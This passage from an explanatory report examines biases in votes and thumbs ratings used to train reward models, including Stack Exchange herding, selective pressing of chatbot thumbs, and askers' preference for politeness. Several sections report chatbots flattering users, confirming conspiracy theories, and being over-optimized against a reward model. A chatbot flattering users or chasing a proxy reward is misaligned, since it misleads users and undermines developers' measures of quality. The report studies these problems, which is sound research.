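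- D is the answer's rank on the page, with 1 at the top, and β (beta) is the community's sensitivity to rank. The fraction 1/(1 + D) is 0.5 at the top and 0.25 in third place.

A computer then searches for the values of q, λ, ν and β that make the recorded votes most probable. It subtracts a penalty of half the sum of their squares, which keeps an answer with only two or three votes from getting an extreme q.

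The last step removes the effect of each answer's circumstances. For each answer, the method keeps q and the length term, plugs in many combinations of R and D from the voting records, and averages the resulting chances of an up-vote. A good answer that stayed at the bottom of the page thus gets credit for how it would have done elsewhere. The paper's formula draws the combinations from answers with the same posting order, so a third-posted answer gets those of other third-posted answers. Taken literally, this would bring back part of the head start for early answers, because they tend to have better positions. Using the same combinations for every answer avoids the problem.

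### A worked example

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and the length term is zero. Answer A has a quality of 0, but it is in first place and 90% of its votes are up-votes. Answer B has a higher quality of 0.5, but it is in third place and only half its votes are up-votes.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| As voters saw them | sigmoid(0 + 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.80 | sigmoid(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.78 |
| Both at R = 0.5 and rank 1 | sigmoid(0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.73 | sigmoid(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.82 |

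A is slightly more likely than B to get an up-vote in the actual circumstances, but B is clearly more likely to get one when the circumstances are equal. Averaging over circumstances ranks B higher, just as fixing R and D at one value does. If the two circumstances in the first row were equally common, A would average 0.74 and B 0.82. When two answers are equally long and the method averages over the same circumstances for both, the one with the higher q always ranks higher.

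The method's rating depends on the order of the votes as well as their total. In one of Liu and colleagues' small tests, one answer got three up-votes and then three down-votes, while another got alternating up-votes and down-votes. Both had a net score of zero, but the method rated the first slightly lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its later voters had down-voted it despite its favourable score.

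### Does the adjustment find better answers?

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated votes, for which they had set each answer's true quality. They compared it with ranking by net votes and with the Chinese Voting Process, an earlier model that corrects mainly for herding. The table gives results for two Stack Exchange communities as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

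| Community and standard | Net votes | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, simulated quality | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Politics, sentiment of comments | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Politics, GPT-4o's helpfulness score | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Code Golf Meta, simulated quality | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Code Golf Meta, sentiment of comments | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
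| Code Golf Meta, GPT-4o's helpfulness score | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The simulation favours the method because the researchers generated the votes with their own formula. Even so, the method was only slightly better than the Chinese Voting Process.

Nobody knows the true quality of real answers, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. In a single prompt, they gave it a question, an answer and readers' comments on the answer. They asked it to rate how positive each comment was, and then how helpful the answer was "considering all the COMMENTS". The two scores are therefore not independent, and a grateful comment could raise both even if the answer was wrong. GPT-4o may also favor a pleasant tone, as human raters do, and the researchers did not check its scores against those of experts.

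By Kendall's tau, the method beat both alternatives in about three-quarters of the 120 largest communities, on either standard, but agreement remains low. Among the eight communities that the paper reports in detail, the best tau on real data was 0.26, which means that the method and GPT-4o put about 63% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. On Code Golf Meta, where users discuss the running of a site for programming puzzles, net votes did better than the method on both real-data standards. The researchers suggest that such discussion sites have little position bias to correct.

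Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the adjusted votes, so whether the adjusted votes make better labels is still unknown. The method also needs the order of the votes, so a developer can't apply it to SHP, which records only final scores and posting times.

### Hidden influences on rank and votes

The method assumes that, apart from length, nothing affects both an answer's standing (its earlier votes and rank) and the next vote. But quality affects both. A good answer collects up-votes, rises up the page, and gets the next up-vote because it is good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that perceived quality affects only the next vote.

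Giving each answer its own q helps, since q can absorb anything that stays constant about the answer. But quality can still be misattributed to herding. Suppose 80% of voters like an answer and nobody looks at its score, so R stays near 0.8. Ignoring rank and length, the formula can reproduce this with q = 1.39 and no herding (λ = 0), or with q = 0.59 and λ = 1, because 0.59 + 0.8 is also 1.39. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so the one with the lower penalty is chosen. The penalty is 0.96 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so the result shows herding even though there was none. In real data, swings in R while an answer has few votes help to tell the two apart, but R soon settles down.

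Reputation causes a different error. If gold badges bring an author extra votes, they do so for as long as the answer receives votes, and the method counts those extra votes as a sign of quality. Liu and colleagues say developers could add reputation to the model. Other influences are harder to record. If an admirer's blog links to an answer, the friendly visitors raise its score, rank and next few votes together, which looks like herding.

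The data also omit people who read an answer and didn't vote. If all 10 readers of one answer up-vote it, and 10 of another answer's 100 readers up-vote it while the rest don't vote, both answers have 10 up-votes in the data. The formula models whether a vote is up or down, but not how many readers it took to get that vote.

### Why tone stays in the adjusted votes

The method can estimate the effects of rank and score because both change over time for a given answer. Tone usually doesn't change, so if voters like warmth, a warm answer benefits at every rank and score, and the method includes that benefit in q.

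In the worked example, B's quality of 0.5 might consist of −0.3 for content and 0.8 for warmth. If A's tone is neutral, its quality of 0 is all content, so A has better content than B. The original votes slightly favoured A, but the adjustment puts B ahead, 0.82 to 0.73, because it removes A's advantages of score and position and leaves B's advantage of tone. The result would be the same if B's 0.5 came entirely from content, so we can't tell from the votes which is true.

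Adding a warmth score to the formula, as Liu and colleagues did with length, wouldn't solve this. If the warmer answers are also the more accurate ones, the formula can't separate the effect of warmth on votes from the effect of accuracy. To separate them, a developer needs information from outside the votes, such as experts' judgments of which answers are correct, or versions of the same answer that differ only in tone.

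## Who presses thumbs up or down, and when

Most people who read a chatbot's reply press neither thumb. Those who do press one usually do so because something about the reply or the conversation prompted them. Whether a rating exists therefore depends partly on what it would have been, so a missing rating also carries information. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". If ratings were missing at random, there would be fewer of them, but they would still be a fair sample of opinion.

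### How often people press each button

Users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat rated only about 200 of its turns, or 0.6%, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Users rated a larger share of messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, but that 69% of users never pressed either button.

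BlenderBot's users gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down about equally often, but Claude's users mostly give thumbs-up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 ratings of Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up. The monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Claude's replies may have improved, or different users may have started rating them, and the ratings alone can't show which.

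Public votes can be lopsided too, as they were on the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) describes Reddit forums that offered only up-votes. A lack of down-votes in such a forum is weak evidence that readers liked a comment.

### Why people use the two buttons differently

In earlier research that Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues review, changing a button's label between "recommend", "like" and "respect" changed how often people pressed it and what they pressed it for. Reddit users rarely follow the site's voting guidelines. On BlenderBot, pressing thumbs-down brought up a question about the reason, so it could take slightly more work than pressing thumbs-up.

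Whether people give feedback also depends on how often they use a chatbot and whether they know they can rate its responses. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely to have used the thumbs buttons. Among 78 people who had not given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could (35%). Of all respondents, 76% said they had used the buttons, but the researchers had recruited some of them partly by asking about feedback, so this figure doesn't describe users in general.

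Dissatisfied users may be more willing to press than satisfied ones. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of BlenderBot's messages, including some that users hadn't rated, which allows a rough check. The thumbs-down figure below is an average over the reasons users gave.

| Users' reaction | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
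| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down | 55,798 | 49% |

Scaling these samples up to all the messages gives an estimated thumbs-up rate of about 2% on good messages and a thumbs-down rate of nearly 6% on bad ones. Only 48% of the thumbs were up, although the crowdworkers judged about 82% of the messages good. Some of that gap may be real disagreement, since the users knew what they had wanted and the crowdworkers had to guess. Still, most messages that got no thumb were good, so a developer who treated a missing thumb as dislike would have mislabelled most of the data.

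### How worse replies can look better

If dissatisfied users press more often than satisfied ones by the same factor for every reply, the ratings understate quality but still rank the replies correctly. The ranking can change if the factor depends on tone. Perhaps users are more inclined to give a friendly reply a thumbs up, and feel rude giving it a thumbs down. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

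| | Correct but blunt | Wrong but warm |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Satisfied users who press up | 1% | 4% |
| Dissatisfied users who press down | 3% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up | 7 | 24 |
| Thumbs-down | 9 | 4 |
| Share of thumbs that are up | 44% | 86% |

The blunt, correct replies satisfied more users, but thumbs up made up almost twice as large a share of the feedback on the warm, wrong ones. Dividing each count by its pressing rate gives the number of users who were satisfied or dissatisfied. The blunt replies had 7/0.01 = 700 satisfied users and 9/0.03 = 300 dissatisfied ones, while the warm replies had 24/0.04 = 600 and 4/0.01 = 400.

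The same calculation works with ratios:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (up-pressing rate / down-pressing rate)

The last term, the effect of selection, is 1/3 for the blunt replies and 4 for the warm ones, a twelvefold difference that outweighs the modest difference in satisfaction. A reward model fitted to these ratings would give the blunt replies a reward of −0.25 and the warm ones 1.79. If every user had pressed a button, the rewards would have been 0.85 for the blunt replies and 0.41 for the warm ones.

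Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to flag conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average for conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. The flagged conversations may have satisfied more people, or their satisfied users may have been more likely to press thumbs up.

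### Why companies seldom know the pressing rates

Of the 1,000 warm replies in the example, 24 get a thumbs-up, 4 get a thumbs-down and 972 get no rating. These counts fit 60% satisfaction if 4% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users press a thumb. They also fit 80% satisfaction if those rates are 3% and 2%, and 20% satisfaction if they are 12% and 0.5%. Collecting more thumbs of the same kind doesn't show which is right, because the satisfaction rate and both pressing rates are unknown and only two of the counts are independent.

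In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how far rough knowledge of pressing rates can fill this gap. They took replies that GPT-4 had already scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as satisfying. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to press a button when dissatisfied as when satisfied, depending on the topic.

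| Method | Estimated share of satisfying replies |
|---|---|
| True share | 62% |
| Raw thumbs | 26% |
| Weighting topics by their share of traffic | 38% |
| Also assuming rough pressing rates | 55% |

Weighting by topic corrects for users rating some topics more often than others, but not for dissatisfied users pressing more often than satisfied ones within a topic. The last method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users press and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Its 95% range was wide, from 38% to 72%, but included the true value, as did its ranges in all 50 repetitions with new simulated users.

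However, the assumptions were close to the simulation's own settings, in which satisfied users also pressed 7% of the time on average. The method can be less accurate than the raw thumbs if it assumes the wrong pressing rates. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to press, it missed by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the raw thumbs.

The counts on a company's feedback dashboard mix satisfaction with willingness to press, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the rates from there. For example, if 79.8% of thumbs are up, as for Claude, then about 91% of replies satisfied their users if dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to press as satisfied ones, but only about 61% did if satisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to press.

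Wang and colleagues study passive signals such as copying. They train one model to estimate whether a user liked a reply and another to estimate whether a user who liked it would act on that, both from the text of the prompt and reply. They use the two estimates to divide uncopied replies into probable likes and dislikes. But a 20% copying rate fits two explanations equally well: 50% of users liked the reply and 40% of those copied it, or 40% liked it and 50% of those copied it. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, and they tested the method on simulated feedback.

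### Meta's thumbs model and its four faults

A company can also learn about selection from its reward model's errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from pairwise comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

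Meta's thumbs-up model predicted the chance that a user would press the button, and it counted no press as a zero. In the example above, such a model would learn to predict a 0.7% chance of a thumbs-up for the blunt replies and 2.4% for the warm ones. In a small test comparing versions of the chatbot, the thumbs-up model gave similar results to the annotators' model. But the researchers found four faults that made it unsafe to train the chatbot directly on the thumbs-up model's scores.

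Users tended to leave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then press thumbs up on the final answer. The model therefore favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions, even though a question may have made the good final answer possible.

Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The model learned to reward flattery, which the researchers compare to OpenAI's sycophancy problem.

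The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model could therefore predict ratings from the type of use rather than the quality of the reply, as Jung and colleagues had warned.

If the user already seemed pleased in earlier turns, the model gave too much weight to that mood and too little to the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these faults, so we can't tell which did the most damage. All four could plausibly occur in other chatbots, although people who chat with characters for fun may press thumbs up or down for different reasons than people who want facts.

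### The failure of version 12

Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

The reward models' scores had been a mixed warning. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 was over-optimized, meaning that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Version 12 also used too many emojis.

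The researchers don't trace the failure to thumbs, so it isn't direct evidence against training on them. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since flattery can hold people's attention. But the failure showed that a reward model's scores could rise while users lost interest, and they cite it, along with the four faults, as a reason to limit the thumbs model's role.

The researchers used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to rank candidate replies. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the models score them, and the company trains the chatbot on the best one if its score is high enough. A flattering reply can still win, but only against other replies that the chatbot already writes, whereas reinforcement learning would keep pushing the chatbot towards whatever raised the score. They also decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and engagement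 rose again in later versions.

### Removing unreliable users from BlenderBot's data

In an older project, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs from the public to build BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3. They worried that some users were pressing the wrong button on purpose, so they trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. If a user's thumbs disagreed with the predictions too often, the researchers removed all of that user's feedback.

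Cleaning the thumbs data raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% on messages that three crowdworkers had judged unanimously. Training on only 22,928 crowdworker ratings gave 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' ratings because crowdworkers also supplied the test labels. Even so, cleaning the thumbs data helped much less than adding ratings from people who had to judge every message they were given.

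Removing users who disagree with the majority can also remove experts. If most people give a warm but wrong answer a thumbs-up, an expert who gives it a thumbs-down looks unreliable. The method also can't recover the opinions of people who never pressed a button.

### Training on thumbs without pairs

Because thumbs ratings don't come in pairs, developers need training methods that work on single replies. One option, described earlier, is to use a classifier as the reward model. Xu and colleagues used theirs to label millions of unrated messages, then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely. For the bad ones they used Cringe loss, which takes each word of a bad message, picks another word the chatbot is likely to produce there, and trains the chatbot to prefer it.

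In tests on a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no clear gain. It worked better to train a reward model on those ratings and use it to label all the messages. The share of replies that the researchers' main reward model classified as good rose from 83.3% to 89.5%. This method makes up for the shortage of ratings but doesn't remove selection bias, because the reward model that fills in the missing labels was trained on ratings from people who chose to give them.

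Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on replies marked good or bad. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO first measures how much more likely the policy has become to write a reply than the base policy was:

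r = log(probability under the policy / probability under the base policy)

It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the base policy in general. Training then tries to raise these values:

- For a good reply: w_good × sigmoid(β(r − z))
- For a bad reply: w_bad × sigmoid(β(z − r))

Good replies gain value as they become more likely, and bad replies as they become less likely. The setting β controls how quickly the value levels off. Because the sigmoid is flat at both ends, a label that strongly contradicts the policy has little influence, which partly protects against stray clicks.

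The separate weights, w_good and w_bad, are useful when one button gets far more presses than the other. The worked example has 31 thumbs-up and 13 thumbs-down, so giving each thumbs-down a weight of about 2.4 makes the two groups count equally.

But reweighting doesn't correct for selection. The blunt replies are now 25% positive and the warm ones 72%, so the worse replies still look better. The weight multiplies every thumbs-down by the same number, even though pressing rates differ between blunt and warm replies. Correcting the bias in this example would take a weight of 100 for each thumbs-up on a blunt reply and 25 for each on a warm one, and a weight of 33 for each thumbs-down on a blunt reply and 100 for each on a warm one. A developer could weight each rating separately, but would need to know the pressing rates to choose the weights.

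### Collecting more representative ratings

The most direct remedy is to choose replies at random and ask the users who received them for a rating. Some will ignore the request, but satisfied and dissatisfied users should differ less in how often they respond. Suppose 60% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied ones answer when asked about the warm replies in the example. The company gets 360 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, or 69% positive, which is much closer to the true 60% than the 86% from voluntary thumbs. The company should also record who doesn't answer, to see which kinds of reply have the most missing ratings.

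A small random sample can help correct a larger set of voluntary thumbs. With 500 answers for each kind of reply, sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. If nearly everyone answered and 60% were satisfied with the warm replies, then 24 voluntary thumbs-up per 1,000 replies would imply that 4% of satisfied users press the button. The company could apply that rate to the rest of its data, as long as it measured the rates separately for different tones and tasks. This corrects the measure of satisfaction, but satisfied users can still be wrong about the facts.

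Comparing replies only within the same type of task, such as coding or romantic role-play, removes differences in pressing that come from the task. Meta had a similar problem with its annotators' reward model, which gave lower scores to longer conversations. When the researchers chose difficult prompts by lowest average score, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, so they switched to prompts whose replies varied most in score. Comparing within a task doesn't remove an effect of tone, though, because warm and blunt replies to the same kind of question can still have different pressing rates.

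Companies should also record which turn a user rated, how many turns came before it and whether the conversation then ended. A developer can then compare closing replies with each other, or leave out goodbyes. In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues had to treat each thumb as a rating of the conversation up to that point, so they couldn't tell which reply prompted it. Recording the turn won't by itself credit a clarifying question for the answer it made possible. To do that, the company would have to ask users about the question separately or have someone judge the exchange as a whole.

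## Does politeness win votes? Askers compared with onlookers

Even if every user rated every reply, a polite reply might still do better than a blunt one with the same content. Stack Exchange is a useful place to check this because two groups judge the same answers. The asker can accept one as the best, and onlookers can vote any of them up or down.

Lee, Rui and Whinston (2019) compared askers with onlookers in *Is Best Answer Really the Best Answer?* According to *Don't Be Rude*, the Texas McCombs business school's summary of the work, Whinston had noticed that askers often liked one answer while other readers favoured another, and he suspected that politeness was the reason. The researchers collected 770,414 answers to 422,980 questions.

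Their hypothesis comes from linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. Its central idea is "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. People want approval, and they also want to be free to act as they choose. Calling a question silly threatens the wish for approval, while ordering someone to read the manual threatens the wish for freedom. A rude answer threatens the asker's face but not an onlooker's, so askers should mind it more.

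The researchers scored each answer's impoliteness by how often it contained five kinds of marker:

- "why" or "how", which can imply doubt about the asker
- negations such as "can't"
- sentences that open with "you", which can sound like commands
- informal titles such as "dude"
- "you can", which can sound like advice

Askers were 8% less likely to accept an answer for every 10% rise in its impoliteness. Onlookers' votes showed no such relation. Askers also forgave rudeness from authors with many reputation points, which Stack Exchange users earn when others vote for their posts.

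### How the researchers estimated the penalty

Lee and colleagues treated each question as a contest between its answers. An answer's total, S, is the sum of its features (impoliteness, length, votes and so on), each multiplied by a weight. The chance that the asker accepts answer A is:

P(accept A) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + …), with one term for each answer

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry rule, and anything the answers share again cancels out. Questions with only one answer or no accepted answer therefore carry no information about the weights, so the researchers dropped them.

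The method's full name is a random-coefficient logit model. "Random coefficient" means that the weights can differ from one question to the next, since some askers may care about politeness more than others. The researchers assumed that the weights follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and spread. No formula gives the probabilities directly, so they sampled up to 350 sets of weights from the curve and averaged the probabilities that resulted.

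For onlookers, the researchers modelled the number of votes an answer received. The table converts the weights in the paper's appendices into percentages, assuming natural logarithms. It uses the broadest sample for each group (30,858 questions for askers and 59,748 for onlookers). The first row is for an author with a reputation of 1.

| Difference in the answer | Odds that the asker accepts it | Votes from onlookers |
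|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score higher by 0.01 | −6% | −0.2% (not significant) |
| 100 more words | +45% | +7% |
| Contains code | +40% | +27% |
| Took twice as long to arrive | +3% | −11% |

The first row shows a large contrast between askers and onlookers, although odds of acceptance and numbers of votes are different quantities. The onlookers' result is also fairly precise. Its 95% range runs from 0.9% fewer votes to 0.4% more, so a penalty anywhere near the askers' 6% is very unlikely.

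Onlookers may not be entirely indifferent, though. The model has a separate variable that, judging by its label, counts second-person words such as "you". Answers with more of these words got significantly fewer votes from onlookers, although the variable's weight for onlookers was well under half its weight for askers.

Texas McCombs does not explain what the 10% rise is measured from, but the appendices suggest it is a typical answer's impoliteness score. In a smaller sample of 10,025 questions, the average weight on impoliteness was −8.29, so a rise of 0.01 multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(−0.0829) = 0.92. This matches the 8% fall if a typical answer scores about 0.1, because a 10% rise would then be 0.01. On this reading, an unknown author whose answer was twice as impolite as a typical one would win 30% of the time against an otherwise equal answer, while a slightly curt answer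 would be only slightly less likely to win.

In the same sample, the weight shrinks as the author's reputation grows:

weight on impoliteness = −8.29 + 1.01 × log(reputation)

The penalty has more than halved at a reputation of 100 and disappears at about 3,600. In the broader sample it disappears at about 11,000, so neither figure is reliable. The analysis had to account for reputation because a simple comparison of polite and impolite answers would also compare beginners with experts. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) found that Stack Exchange users with the highest reputations make less polite requests than those with the lowest.

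Askers seem to differ a lot. In the broader sample, the weights have an average of −6.55 and a standard deviation of 9.6, which implies that about a quarter of askers prefer the ruder of two answers from an unknown author. This result is partly due to the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve, since a wide bell curve always has a tail on the other side of zero. But if some people do like bluntness, a reward model trained on everyone's ratings will learn the majority's taste and apply it to those people too.

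### Rudeness or bad news?

The markers are a crude measure of rudeness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had five people rate the politeness of each of more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. They scaled the ratings to average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Wikipedia requests with a sentence opening with "you" averaged −0.30 and those with direct questions averaged −0.27, so two of the five markers have some support. The closest phrasings to "you can" on their list were "can you" and "will you". Requests with either one averaged 0.09, which is not clearly different from average.

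The markers may also work differently in answers than in requests. "You can't do that in this version" contains two of them and may simply be true. An asker who wanted a way to do it may wait for a better answer, while an onlooker can recognise that the answer is correct and vote for it. Likewise, "Why do you need this?" may begin good advice that the asker doesn't want to hear. Askers who dislike bad news would produce the same results as askers who dislike rudeness.

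A penalty for rudeness would teach a reward model only to favour courtesy, but a penalty for bad news would teach it to favour replies that don't tell users they are wrong. Lee acknowledges in UConn's *Please, Thank You, and the Impact of Online Politeness* that people interpret politeness differently and that politeness has no universal indicators.

The researchers' randomized experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, gets closer to separating tone from content. They wrote a polite and an impolite answer to each of ten questions about the site. The results again supported a politeness bias. Since the researchers chose each answer's tone, the bias can't come from rude people writing worse answers.

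However, the impolite answers in the experiment are much ruder than "can't". One calls the instructions foolproof unless the reader has a serious problem with English, and another scolds the asker for not checking them before posting. The experiment is good evidence that people mark down insults, but weak evidence that the five markers detect them.

The paired answers also differ in more than courtesy. Only the impolite answer to a question about transferring earnings to a bank names the page to use. The impolite answer to a question about whether earnings are taxable begins "Most definitely", while the polite one says that they may be. Several polite answers apologise for possible mistakes. If people prefer confident answers, this hedging made the polite versions less appealing, so the experiment may have understated the benefit of courtesy.

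### Onlookers and doubt

Readers of news comments seem to prefer confidence. In *Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions*, Evans, Stavrova and colleagues (2021) analysed 1.9 million comments from the *New York Times* website. Of these, 1.4 million were direct comments on articles and the rest were replies. They gave each comment a doubt score that rose with words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" and fell with words such as "always" and "never".

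Direct comments that scored one standard deviation higher on doubt drew 4.8–7.0% fewer recommendations from other readers, depending on the controls used. That is a loss of one or two from the average of 26. Readers punished tentative words about four times as strongly as they rewarded words that expressed certainty. Comments with a more cheerful tone also drew about 2% fewer recommendations with the fullest set of controls.

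These effects are small and correlational. The score also treats uncertainty about a fact and distrust of a politician as the same kind of doubt. Still, it was more strongly related to recommendations than 35 of the 38 other language measures that Evans and colleagues tried. The finding is a reason not to treat onlookers as neutral judges. They may forgive a brusque answer but mark down an honest "I'm not sure", which could count against a chatbot that hedges.

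### Why insults can win votes

On political pages, rude comments can do better than civil ones. In *10 Things We Learned by Analyzing 9 Million Comments from The New York Times* (2016), the Center for Media Engagement searched 9.6 million comments for partisan words and for uncivil ones such as "dumb", "bigot" and "liar". Comments that mentioned the political right got 3.4 more recommendations than those that didn't, and comments that also contained an uncivil word got 7.0 more than those with neither. A gain of 7.0 is large, since the average comment got between 8 and 15 recommendations in the months for which the center gives figures. The center does not give a figure for uncivil words alone, so they may help only when they accompany a partisan remark.

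For *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues collected nearly 6.5 million Facebook comments on news posts from 33 outlets over 11 days in October 2018. They scored the comments with Google's Perspective, a classifier that predicts the share of people who would call a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Likes rose with toxicity up to about the 80th percentile, then fell. About half of readers would consider the most popular comments toxic. The *New York Times* result fits this pattern, because moderators there had already rejected 14.5% of comments, including more than half of those with profanity, so the incivility that readers rewarded was milder.

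The theory of face can explain both these results and those from Stack Exchange. On Stack Exchange, a rude answer is aimed at the person who decides whether to accept it. On a news page, the insult usually lands on a politician or the other party's supporters, so a reader who dislikes them loses nothing and may enjoy it. Liking a political comment is also partly taking sides, whereas a vote on Stack Exchange is supposed to reflect whether the answer helps. Kim and colleagues found that the link between toxicity and likes was stronger on the pages of partisan outlets, as this explanation predicts. They also found that people who often comment on politics are more partisan than others, but they did not survey the people who liked the comments.

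If the explanation is right, askers reward respect for themselves, but not necessarily for others. A chatbot user who complains about a colleague might give a thumbs-up to a reply that insults the colleague. A test that measured only the politeness of the chatbot's language would miss this.

### Are chatbot users like askers?

A chatbot user who rates a reply with a thumb also wrote the prompt, so they are most like the asker on Stack Exchange. Paid raters usually judge replies to other people's prompts, so they are more like onlookers. This suggests that thumbs ratings reward politeness more than paid raters' comparisons do, but that is an inference, since none of the voting studies included chatbots.

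The gap may be smaller with chatbots. A curt public reply from a person may hurt more than a curt private one from a machine. Chatbots are also rarely rude, and most of the Stack Exchange evidence concerns a penalty for rudeness, not a bonus for extra warmth. Finally, accepting an answer means choosing among competing answers, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one reply on its own.

Paid raters may also care about tone more than onlookers on Stack Exchange do. Participants in the experiment by Isley and colleagues preferred the more receptive replies even though they had not written the posts. Perhaps people pay more attention to tone when asked to assess a reply than when looking for a fix to a programming problem. Hiring outsiders may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

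Recent experiments with chatbot users support the inference as it applies to askers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked with one of several versions of a chatbot. On average, they rated the "objective" version 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. The ordinary version also scored higher than the objective one and did not differ significantly from the sycophantic versions. Users may therefore penalize a lack of respect more than they reward flattery. This would fit with Isley and colleagues' finding that adding courtesy to chatbot-drafted replies brought little gain. Despite the lower rating, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the others.

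*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with 33% in an even split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. We'd expect this if face matters to askers, but the sycophantic chatbots in both experiments probably also agreed with users more, so the results don't isolate the effect of tone.

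Neither experiment compared users with onlookers who read the same conversations. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, used only onlookers. It suggests that people may notice flattery more readily when it is directed at someone else, and leaves the comparison with users to future work.

A direct test would randomly give users a warm or a plain version of the same reply to their own questions. After they rated it, onlookers would read the exchange and rate it too. Suppose 80% of users approve of the warm replies and 65% of the plain ones, compared with 73% and 70% of onlookers. Warmth then adds 15 percentage points for users and 3 for onlookers, and the 12-point difference is the effect of being the asker. Each participant should play both roles, so that the difference can't come from having different people in each group. Planting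 a factual error in half the replies would also show whether warmth increases approval of wrong answers more among askers than onlookers.

### Giving onlookers more weight

Lee and colleagues want question-and-answer sites to rely less on the asker's choice. They recommend displaying the vote count more prominently and replacing the label "best answer" with a neutral one, such as "asker-accepted answer", according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Civility Still Matters to Some in Cyberspace*. Whinston would also highlight the answers most popular with all users over those that askers select.

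A developer who turns public votes into labels faces the same choice. Suppose a polite answer has 7 up-votes and the asker's acceptance, while a blunt one has 10 up-votes. Under the rule that Anthropic used for Stack Exchange, the polite answer scores 3 + 1 = 4 and beats the blunt one, which scores 3. Under the *WorldPM* rule, acceptance counts as one extra vote, so the blunt answer wins by 10 to 8. If politeness got the polite answer accepted, only the first rule passes the asker's bias on to the reward model.

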